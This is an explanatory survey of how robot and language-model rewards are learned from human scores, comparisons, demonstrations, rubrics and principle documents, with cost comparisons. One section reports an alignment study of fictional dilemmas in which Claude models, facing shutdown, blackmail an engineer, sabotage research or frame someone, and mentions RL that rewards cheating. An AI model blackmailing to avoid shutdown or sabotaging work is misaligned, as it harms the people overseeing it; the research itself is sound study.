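The clock can't label real failures. If a robot carries a cup across the kitchen and drops it in front of the dishwasher, its progress could be 0.8 or 0.1. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid the question by using comparisons, since it's enough to know that the attempt was worse than a success. Their model, Robometer, learns progress from successful demonstrations, as ReWiND does, and also learns which of two videos better fulfils an instruction. The pairs require no new human judgements:

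- a success and a failure at the same task
- a video of the requested task and a video of another task
- a demonstration and the same demonstration partly played backwards

Robometer builds on Qwen3-VL, a pretrained vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It also predicts whether the task is finished, so a person no longer has to signal success. Its training set is more than 20 times as large as RoboReward's:

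| Source of the recordings | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly successful robot demonstrations | 846,139 | 79.9% |
| Robot data that includes failures | 140,299 | 13.2% |
| Humans and robots doing matching tasks | 35,902 | 3.4% |
| Humans only | 37,030 | 3.5% |

To test the model, Liang and colleagues made new recordings at three universities, some with robots that were not in the training data. They give the number of recordings as 976 in the text and 571 in a table. They measured how closely predicted progress rises with time in successful videos, and how well the model ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. A ranking score of 1 is a perfect order, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is the reverse order.

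| Training | Rise with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons added | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With real failures added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The ranking score is more informative than the score for rising with time, because a stopwatch would get a perfect score on the latter. If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. The two versions of RoboReward scored 0.50 and 0.47. RoboReward grades attempts from 1 to 5, and creates its examples of failure by pairing a successful video with an instruction for a different task. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data, so its lead comes from both its method and its extra data.

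A reward model seems to need both pretraining on images and text and training on robot data. ReWiND's small network scored 0.01 even when trained on Robometer's full dataset. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model asked to estimate progress from shuffled frames, scored 0.19, though stronger general-purpose models have appeared since.

Liang and colleagues then used the rewards to improve a real robot arm. Its starting policy, π₀, had already learned from many demonstrations but succeeded at these tasks only a fifth of the time. The success rates after 10,000 steps of practice, which took up to 45 minutes on the one-stage task, come from 20 attempts each:

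| Task | Before practice | With RoboReward | With Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Two stages | 20% | 20% | 70% |

RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt and reinforced the mistake. In a test by Robometer's own developers, the robot succeeded 17 times on the first task with Robometer and 11 times with the smaller version of RoboReward. The gap on the second task is less likely to be due to luck. People still had to put the objects back after each attempt.

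Robometer is weaker in settings far from its training data. On a separate collection of robot failures and corrections, its ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after further training on that collection. It also can't assess what a camera doesn't show, such as how firmly a gripper holds a cup. It processes only eight frames at a time, so it may miss an important event in a long task.

### Newer models and the human data behind them

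If progress is measured by elapsed time and someone spends half of a demonstration lining up the gripper, that step counts as half of the progress. *Yuheng* (2026) replaces elapsed time with labels for what has been accomplished, and gives the model reference images of key moments along with the instruction. The images make the estimate more precise, but the user again has to supply more than a sentence. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) introduces a benchmark of attempts that go wrong and then recover, in which progress doesn't rise steadily. *Dream2Reward*, by contrast, learns from successful demonstrations alone.

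All these models still depend on human data, although the user of a finished model doesn't see it. The vision-language model at the core of Robometer was trained on human-made pictures and text. Four fifths of Robometer's training set consists mainly of demonstrations, most of them by people steering robots. The total of more than a million entries overstates the number of demonstrations, because one recording can appear several times, once per camera or subtask. In one source, 34,098 long recordings became 216,911 entries. Failed attempts take less human work, since nearly three quarters of the data that includes them comes from simulators. The researchers also had to check by hand, for each source, when the task was finished, because people often keep recording after that point.

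Large collections of recordings from other robots can't yet replace demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings, at least for a small model. When Zhang and colleagues kept 356,000 such recordings in the training data but removed the few demonstrations from the test environment, ReWiND's score for ranking failures, near-successes and successes fell from 0.82 to 0.18.

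## How do language-model developers use scores, demonstrations and written instructions?

The terms used for the kitchen robot also apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The policy is the model itself, which gives every possible next token a probability. Adding a given token to a given state always produces the same new text. Most methods give one reward for the finished answer, and many treat the whole answer as a single action.

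### Written answers as demonstrations

Here a demonstration is a good answer to a prompt. Developers use such answers for supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning under another name. Training minimises

loss = −Σ ln π(next token | prompt and answer so far)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the demonstrated answer. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30.

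The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three stages:

| Stage | Training prompts | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | A written answer to each prompt |
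| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of several model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Only the prompts |

The contractors also wrote 11,295 of the prompts in the first stage, because customers weren't yet sending GPT-3 many instructions. In 73% of comparisons, people preferred the finished model's answers to those of a model trained only on demonstrations.

Supervised fine-tuning has the same weakness as the drone on the forest trail. During training, the model continues text that an expert wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes.

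### Inferring a reward from expert answers

Inverse reinforcement learning lets a language model train on text it generates. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts AVRIL, the Bayesian method that MAVRL also builds on. It adds two outputs to a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. One gives a value Q to each possible next token, and the other gives a mean and a standard deviation for the reward of the text so far. Training uses the same three penalties as MAVRL and produces a reward for every token. For text, the first penalty is identical to supervised fine-tuning.

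On general instructions, Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters trained this way won 58% of comparisons with models trained by supervised fine-tuning and lost 35%. On mathematics, they won 47% and lost 43%. The demonstrations came from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, not from people.

The same method also produced reward models using only the preferred answer from each comparison. In five of six tests, these models ranked new pairs of answers more accurately than Bradley–Terry models trained on both answers. But five of their six accuracies match, to two decimal places, those of a variant that also used the rejected answers, so the published table may contain an error. The reward models also had only 117 to 140 million parameters.

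More recent work applies IRL to reasoning. Much of the recent progress there has come from reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Nobody has such a checker for poetry or financial analysis, though expert examples are plentiful. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, therefore infer the reward from expert answers alone. Their method, RARO, starts from a gradient much like that of maximum-entropy IRL:

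gradient ∝ (average ∇r over expert answers) − (average ∇r over the model's answers)

The reward r comes from a critic, a language model that reasons about an answer before judging it. In a first version, the critic saw one answer and judged whether the expert had written it, like GAIL's classifier. As the model's answers improved, the critic's accuracy fell to chance and training became unstable. RARO instead shows the critic an expert answer and a model answer side by side, and lets it call a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, the model gets 1 if the critic picks the model's answer, and each gets a reward between 0 and 1 for a tie. If the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, its best strategy is to call one whenever its chance of picking the expert's answer is below 55%. A single language model both writes the answers and acts as the critic.

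The tests used Qwen2.5, a family of models that had not been trained to reason. In Countdown, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of math problems. The last column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath, 7 billion | Poetry, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
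| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

In Countdown, the RARO model learned to try a combination and backtrack when the result was too high, which the fine-tuned model did not do. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, the RARO model reached 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the token limit. A checker still gives better results where one exists, and the poetry result depends on one judge's preferences.

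Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn from the expert's reasoning as well as the answer. A classifier trained only to distinguish expert text from model text might learn to recognise the expert's style, so they count the model's own reasoning as a good example if it ends in the same answer as the expert's, and add expert reasoning with deliberate errors to the bad examples. The classifier gives each token a probability D of belonging to good reasoning. The token's reward is ln(D/(1 − D)), which is 1.39 when D = 0.8 and 0 when D = 0.5.

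Fanconi and colleagues tried rewards on every token, on every fifteenth token and on the last token only. With the best version chosen for each of nine combinations of model and dataset, their method beat supervised fine-tuning in seven. Rewarding more of the tokens usually made training worse. On a set of arithmetic problems, one model reached 85.8% with a reward based on the last token and 38.4% with a reward on every token, compared with 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning. The learned reward can also locate the step where a piece of reasoning goes wrong, with up to 86% accuracy. In arithmetic, comparing the final answer with the expert's is nearly what a checker does, although the researchers describe their method as needing no checker.

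### Scores for separate qualities

People can also score answers one at a time. For NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, they scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines for the first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), define a coherent answer as one that doesn't contradict or repeat itself, and a simple answer as one that uses words children can understand.

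Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected the second dataset, *HelpSteer2*, which has scores for 21,362 answers, two for each prompt. At least three people scored each answer, because single human scores are unreliable. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, started at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after the team clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.79 after they dropped disputed answers. They also kept only the three scores that agreed best for each answer, which automatically raises the agreement figure. In all, they discarded about half of the scores.

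The reward model is a language model with one extra layer that outputs five numbers. Training minimises the average squared error, as in Deep TAMER. If people gave an answer 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3.5 and 2, the squared errors are 0.25 and 1.

Separate scores help a reward model distinguish length from quality. Longer answers are often better, so a model trained on comparisons may learn to reward length itself. A model trained on HelpSteer2 predicts verbosity as a separate number, and in this dataset verbosity is almost uncorrelated with helpfulness (0.06, compared with 0.94 for correctness). Scores also put answers to different prompts on one scale, unlike Bradley–Terry rewards, which depend only on differences between answers to the same prompt.

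Wang, Dong and colleagues tested their reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher reward. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 got 88.8%. The same model got 79.1% and 73.9% when trained on two older sets of comparisons, but only 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had the same kind of scores, given by one person per answer. Scoring answers in this format was therefore not enough to produce a good reward model. HelpSteer2's answers were scored more carefully and came from stronger models.

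NVIDIA has since moved towards other kinds of feedback. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) added comparisons of the same answers and combined them with the scores. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), people wrote comments on answers, and others used the comments to edit the answers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons for *HelpSteer3-Preference* on a scale from "much better" to "much worse", with specialists judging the questions on science and code. The five scores are still used in work such as *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), where a language model assigns them, using human scores as reference points.

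### Thumbs up or down

The simplest score is a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trains a language model on such labels without a separate reward model. It takes its name from two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The implied reward of an answer is

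r = ln(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where π is the probability that the model now gives the answer and π_ref the probability before this training. The reference point, z₀, is the average r of the answers that the model currently produces. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the loss, as *SLIME* (2026) gives it, is

λ_D·(1 − σ(β·(r − z₀))) for a thumbs up

λ_U·σ(β·(r − z₀)) for a thumbs down

Suppose training has doubled the probability of an answer, so r = 0.69, and z₀ = 0.2. With β and both λ equal to 1, the loss is 0.38 if the answer has a thumbs up and 0.62 if it has a thumbs down. Training reduces the loss by making answers with a thumbs up more likely and answers with a thumbs down less likely. If thumbs up are rare, the developer can raise λ_D to give each one more weight.

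The curve σ is steepest at the reference point z₀, where its slope is 0.25, and almost flat far from it. If r is 4 below z₀, the slope is only 0.018, so a thumbs up for that answer has a fourteenth of the effect it would have at z₀. This limits the damage from a mistaken click, but also makes it hard to teach the model a good answer to which it assigns a very low probability.

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains a language model directly on comparisons. To train KTO, they split each comparison into a thumbs up for the preferred answer and a thumbs down for the other. This discards the record of which answers were compared with each other, but KTO still did as well as DPO or better with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also matched DPO when trained on up to 90% fewer good answers. They also tested a cruder method that used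 the loss from PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with rewards of +1 and −1. PPO normally has the model write new answers during training, but this method used only the recorded ones. It matched DPO on every model but the largest. *Step-KTO* (2025) extends KTO to the individual steps of a mathematical solution.

### How much better?

Many developers ask people not only which answer is better but by how much, then ignore part of the reply. The annotators for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference. In training, Meta treated the two strongest as equal and discarded the rest, as Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They propose to treat each grade as a probability Z that the first answer is better, and to minimise

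loss = −Z·ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − Z)·ln σ(r₂ − r₁)

If "slightly better" means Z = 0.8, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by ln 4 = 1.39. For a tie, Z = 0.5 and the loss is lowest when the rewards are equal. With yes-or-no labels, Z is always 1 or 0, so each label on its own pushes the two rewards apart without limit.

Liu and colleagues trained two small reward models, based on Llama and Gemma, on the same pairs with different labels. These are their accuracies on RewardBench, which differs from the training data:

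| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| With ties | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |

Most of the benefit came from allowing ties. On pairs similar to the training data, the labels made almost no difference. The grades came from a strong reward model instead of people, and the researchers made sure the grades were right on average. Human annotators may use "slightly better" too freely or too rarely, so Liu and colleagues suggest telling them that the label means 75% of people would agree. The experiment tested only graded comparisons, so it doesn't show whether finer scores for single answers would help.

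### Principles and rubrics

Written instructions can replace some human judgements. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, a "constitution", and had a language model judge answers by it. They used these judgements to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers, without any human labels for harm. They could change the objective by editing the list instead of collecting new labels.

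A rubric is more specific, because it lists what a good answer to one prompt should contain. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to turn such a list into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model can judge whether the answer meets it. A checker for mathematics is then a rubric with one criterion.

Suppose a user writes that a glass has broken in the dishwasher and asks what to do. The reward in this example is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

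| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to switch the machine off first | 5 | Yes | No |
| Says to wear thick gloves | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says to check the filter for splinters | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Many developers train on such rewards with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, the adjusted rewards are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the model more likely to write the first answer and less likely to write the last.

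Swapping the weights for the switch and the gloves gives answer B 0.7 and answer A 0.5. Someone has to choose these weights, just as someone has to choose the penalty for a broken cup. A rubric therefore brings back part of the problem that learned rewards were meant to solve, although it can include criteria that no ordinary program could check. A language model often writes the rubric too.

Rubrics can also supplement a checker. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system that used checkers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions. The system did better with both than with either alone. Another system used rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that a checker would have accepted.

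### Documents that explain the principles

Developers can also use a text to shape a model without turning the text into a reward. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of making Anthropic's Claude models behave well in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model about to be shut down can blackmail an engineer to prevent the shutdown. In others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

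They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations of an assistant resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. They had used a language model to select these demonstrations, and selecting them with Anthropic's reward model for human preferences worked even worse. When the demonstrations also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set, in which the assistant advises a user facing a dilemma, worked at least as well.

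They then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, all written by language models. The models were trained to predict the next token, as in pretraining, so no judge scored anything. After some ordinary training on chats, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. (The 19% can't be compared directly with the 3%, which is an average over three dilemmas.) The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

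Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. They suspect this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chats mainly teach them how to behave. Training on documents avoids expressing honesty as a number, but it doesn't produce a reward model that could judge new answers. They stress that it can't replace good rewards. If the reinforcement learning that follows rewards the model for cheating, they don't expect the documents to prevent it.

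### Which source supplies most of the signal?

Older published figures suggest that developers relied more on comparisons than on other kinds of human labels. InstructGPT used rankings for 2.6 times as many prompts as it used demonstrations for, and Meta reported over a million comparisons for Llama 2. For Llama 3, Meta reported only a combined total of 10 million examples for fine-tuning and preference modelling. In 2024, Wang, Dong and colleagues found that most leading developers gave little detail about their preference data.

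Much of the training signal for reasoning now comes from checkers, which are hand-written rewards that don't use human scores, demonstrations or written instructions. Checkers work well in mathematics and programming because a correct answer is far easier to define than good driving.

Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic aligns Claude with documents, demonstrations and a varied set of reinforcement-learning tasks, but they don't say how much each contributes or how much of the reward in those tasks comes from people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models to do the labelling.

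## How much human time and data does each source cost?

A trainer watching a game can score it about once a second, while someone comparing two long answers to a difficult question may need seven minutes. Much of this gap comes from how long a person has to watch or read before judging, though the kind of label also explains part of it.

### Scores

Trainers using Deep TAMER gave about 1,000 live scores in 15 minutes, or one every 0.9 seconds. (Warnell and colleagues also say that a score typically arrived every 25 steps, which would be one every 1.25 seconds.) Crowdworkers in the study by Yu and colleagues scored 200 recorded clips in just under 30 minutes, or one every 9 seconds.

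This doesn't mean that live trainers judge ten times as fast, because the half hour also included a consent form, instructions and a click after every clip. The 200 clips themselves lasted 10 minutes in total. Live trainers also never wait for the next clip. When White and colleagues tested people on clips of one to two seconds, they gave 14.03 grades per minute, or one every 4.3 seconds.

An easy task may need few scores. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023), about 300 scores were enough to train a simulated robot to press a button. The screen also showed four earlier attempts and their scores, to keep the scoring consistent. At 9 seconds each, 300 scores would take 45 minutes.

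### Demonstrations

Someone who demonstrates a task on a real robot also has to put the objects back afterwards, and some attempts fail. The time per usable demonstration is therefore

(time per attempt + time to reset) / share of attempts that succeed

If an attempt takes a minute, resetting takes another minute and a quarter of attempts fail, each usable demonstration takes 120/0.75 = 160 seconds on average. If half of the attempts fail, it takes 240 seconds.

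The number of demonstrations needed varies even more than the time each one takes. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator, with features chosen in advance, one two-minute demonstration per driving style was enough. By contrast, adapting a large, general-purpose robot model to a new task now typically takes hundreds of high-quality demonstrations, according to Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview of a 2025 conference talk. People usually give these demonstrations by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely. At 160 seconds each, 300 of them would take more than 13 hours. They also require a skilled operator, so Bıyık considers them out of reach for ordinary users.

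### Written comments

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) timed three kinds of human input on the same task, summarising Reddit posts. On average, people took 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a comment on one, and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary as a demonstration. A comment therefore took about three times as long as a comparison, and only 13 seconds less than a demonstration. At these rates, 5,000 examples, the size of the paper's largest training set, would take 85 hours of comparing, 253 hours of commenting or 272 hours of writing summaries.

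The ratio is much smaller when reading takes most of the time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people judged pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions. A plain comparison took 419 seconds. When people also marked the passages they liked or disliked, it took 455 seconds, only 9% more. The researchers then added a synthetic pair for every disliked passage, so each marked-up pair yielded 10.4 training pairs on average, or one for every 44 seconds of human time. These pairs all concern the same two answers, so they probably teach a model less than 10.4 separate comparisons would.

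With robots, a comment can be quicker to give than a comparison, because the person watches one attempt instead of two. Bıyık reports that learning from language was almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons. In Yang and colleagues' spoon task, each comment took only 11.3% less time than a comparison. Both figures can be right if a comment also carries more information, so that the robot can learn from fewer of them.

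### Christiano and colleagues' comparisons

The usual reference point for human time and data is a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which agents learned from contractors' comparisons of pairs of short clips, without access to the task's own reward. Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds. For eight simulated robot tasks, each agent learned from 700 comparisons, or roughly 35 to 58 minutes of work. For seven Atari games, each agent learned from 5,500 comparisons, which took about five hours.

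On the robot tasks, agents trained from human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually between half as useful and just as useful as error-free comparisons generated by a program, depending on the task. On one task, with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

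Agents trained on human comparisons improved substantially in most Atari games. In the racing game Enduro, they beat the same kind of agent trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. But in Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single training run.

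An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps, which is 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. The 5,500 pairs of clips that people compared contained at most 275,000 of those steps, or 0.55%. Training took about a day on a fast computer and cost around $25, while the five hours spent comparing clips would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Halving the number of comparisons would therefore reduce the total cost by about 30%.

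The method also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

Clip length also affects how long people spend judging. Very short clips waste time because people need a moment to understand what they are seeing. For longer clips, judging time grows roughly in proportion to length. The agent learned more per clip from longer clips but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which people no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening. Whole attempts take much longer to compare. In *FARPLS* (2024), a study of how people judge robot trajectories, participants compared 36 pairs of pick-and-place attempts in 15.4 minutes on average, or 26 seconds per pair. The fastest participant took 6 minutes and the slowest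 took 22.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons were better than scores by training a reward model on scores instead. A program scored each clip with its true total reward, and the model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, probably because rewards varied widely in size. That makes exact numbers hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. In Atari, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

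This experiment is weak evidence against human scores, because the scores in it contained no human error. It shows that a network may have trouble fitting numerical scores. The researchers also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, but this experiment didn't test that.

### The costs side by side

| Human input | Source | Time per label | Amount | Skill | Agent practice | Pretraining data |
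|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live scores, Bowling | Warnell and colleagues, 2017 | 0.9 s | 1,000 in 15 min | Novice with 10 min of practice | About 18,000 steps | Screens from random play |
| Scores of 3-second clips | Yu and colleagues, 2023 | 9 s | 200 in 30 min | Crowdworker | – | None |
| Good-or-bad grades, short clips | White and colleagues, 2024 | 4.3 s | 421 in 30 min | Novice | 4 million steps | None |
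| Comparisons, short clips | White and colleagues, 2024 | 6.9 s | 261 in 30 min | Novice | 4 million steps | None |
| Comparisons, simulated robots | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 3–5 s | 700 in 35–58 min | Mostly contractors with instructions | Millions of steps | None |
| Comparisons, Atari | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | 3–5 s | 5,500 in about 5 h | Contractor who has tried the game | 50 million steps | None |
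| Driving demonstration | Abbeel and Ng, 2004 | 2 min | 1 | Can steer the simulated car | 30 rounds of reinforcement learning | None |
| Teleoperated demonstrations | Bıyık, 2025 | – | Hundreds per task | Trained operator | None if cloned | Up to hundreds of thousands of demonstrations |
| Written summaries | *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, 2023 | 196 s | 5,000 in 272 h | Writing | None | GPT-3's training text |
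| Comments on summaries | *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, 2023 | 183 s | 5,000 in 253 h | Reading and writing | None | GPT-3's training text |
| Comparisons with marked passages | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, 2025 | 455 s | – | Careful reading | None | A language model's training text |
| One instruction, with ReWiND | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | – | 75–100 demonstrations shared by many tasks | Steering the robot | 1 h on a real robot | 356,000 robot recordings |

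The rows are not strictly comparable because the tasks differ and the agents reached different levels of skill. The times are also measured from different starting points. Yu and colleagues' half hour covers the whole session, while Deep TAMER's 15 minutes excludes the trainers' preparation. The totals for summaries are the average time multiplied by 5,000.

The number of labels needed also depends on how the algorithm selects questions. Bıyık reports that picking the most informative comparisons made learning ten times as data-efficient as the best earlier methods. Christiano and colleagues picked pairs on which several reward models gave conflicting predictions, and found that this worked worse than random selection on some tasks.

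*On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, lists fatigue, distraction, misunderstandings and uneven working speed among the problems that simulated feedback leaves out. In Christiano and colleagues' hopping task, for example, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule. Paid workers' labels may also not reflect what the designer wants. In one project the Kaufmann paper describes, paid workers agreed with the researchers on only 46% of judgements about summaries, although the researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of a small sample.

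### When comparing beats scoring

A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible answers, so it could carry up to log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. Kharyal and colleagues argue that comparisons may therefore take more human time than grades. This difference in information can't explain the results of White and colleagues' user study, where people chose between only two grades, so a grade also carried at most one bit. A comparison took 62% longer than a grade in that study, so any advantage grades had in information per minute came from speed.

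Anyone with two scores can also work out which is higher, so scores might seem to contain everything that a comparison does. But this is only true if people compare things by scoring each one in their heads. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks, each given to 100 online workers. Some workers estimated a number for each item, and others picked the larger of two. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted how often each group got the order wrong. Five of the tasks had known answers:

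| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time for the task, comparing | Time for the task, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

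People made fewer errors when they compared items directly, perhaps partly because a strict or generous standard affects both items equally and cancels out. The times seem to contradict White and colleagues' findings, but they are for a whole task, and the version with pairs may have required fewer answers. Estimating the distance between two cities is also harder than calling a clip good or bad. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about 10 seconds to rate a caption and were not significantly faster at comparing captions, probably because they had to read twice as much.

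Shah and colleagues also worked out when the lower error makes up for the missing information. Suppose people give n labels in total, spread evenly over d clips. A score equals the clip's true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ_c. The average squared error of the estimated qualities is then

error from scores = σ_c²·d/n

For comparisons, the person perceives the true difference between two clips plus noise with a standard deviation of σ_o, and picks whichever clip seems better. The error has the same form:

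error from comparisons = K·σ_o²·d/n

Because d/n appears in both formulas, which method is better depends on the noise and the constant K, not on the number of labels. Shah and colleagues prove limits on K, but these are too wide to be useful in practice. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and σ_o = 1, K could be anything from about 0.00002 to 10,000. For many clips of nearly equal quality, with every pair compared equally often, a standard large-sample calculation gives K = π/4, or about 0.79.

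Take σ_o = 1, which means that a person picks the better of two clips 84% of the time if their qualities differ by one point. The methods are then equally good when σ_c² = 0.79, or σ_c = 0.89:

| Noise in a score, σ_c | Error from scores, in units of d/n | Error from comparisons, in units of d/n | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.79 | Scores |
| 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Equal |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.79 | Comparisons |

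With a noise of 2, people would have to give about five times as many scores as comparisons for the same accuracy. If a comparison takes 62% longer than a score, people can make fewer comparisons in the same time, and the error from comparisons rises to 1.27. Scores are then the better use of time up to a noise of 1.13.

When Shah and colleagues estimated the true values from five workers' answers, comparisons gave about half the squared error of scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a slightly lower error for piano notes. Scores had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but this is effectively a tie given how much the results varied between groups of workers. Comparisons gave a better ranking on all three tasks.

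They advise designers to collect a few labels of each kind on items with known answers, measure the noise, and then choose which kind to use. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the analysis, also assumes that the designer knows both noise levels or can measure them. This may be difficult for robot behaviour, because a designer who knew the true quality of a clip would have little need for a reward model.

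### Ten hours for one robot task

Suppose a designer has ten hours of one person's time to teach a robot arm to put a cup in a dishwasher. How much input the person can provide depends on several assumptions:

- Instructions, practice and breaks take one hour, which leaves 32,400 seconds.
- The robot practises in a simulator, so nobody has to supervise it.
- Live scores come at Deep TAMER's rate of one every 0.9 seconds.
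- Comparing two recorded attempts takes 26 seconds, as in *FARPLS*.
- Scoring one attempt takes 16 seconds, which keeps the ratio that White and colleagues measured.
- Writing a comment takes 78 seconds, three times as long as a comparison.
- A usable demonstration takes 160 seconds, including resets and failures.

| Source | Labels in nine hours | Number used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Live scores | 36,000 | About 1,000 for Bowling |
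| Scores of recorded attempts | 2,025 | About 300 for pressing a button |
| Comparisons | 1,246 | 700 for a simulated robot task |
| Written comments | 415 | 20 per person for the spoon task |
| Demonstrations | 202 | Hundreds for a new robot task |

For an easy task, ten hours would probably be enough with any of these sources. The figure for live scores is unrealistic, because trainers in earlier studies gave many scores at first and few later. The figure for comments depends heavily on the assumed writing time. If a comment takes 11.3% less time than a comparison, as in the spoon task, a person could write about 1,400 comments in nine hours.

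An instruction takes less than a minute to write, but a reward model such as ReWiND first needs demonstrations from the robot's own surroundings. Collecting 100 of them would take 4.4 hours and leave 4.6 hours for supervised practice on the real robot, whereas ReWiND's own test used one hour of practice. The same demonstrations can serve many later tasks, so the average collection time per task falls with each new instruction.

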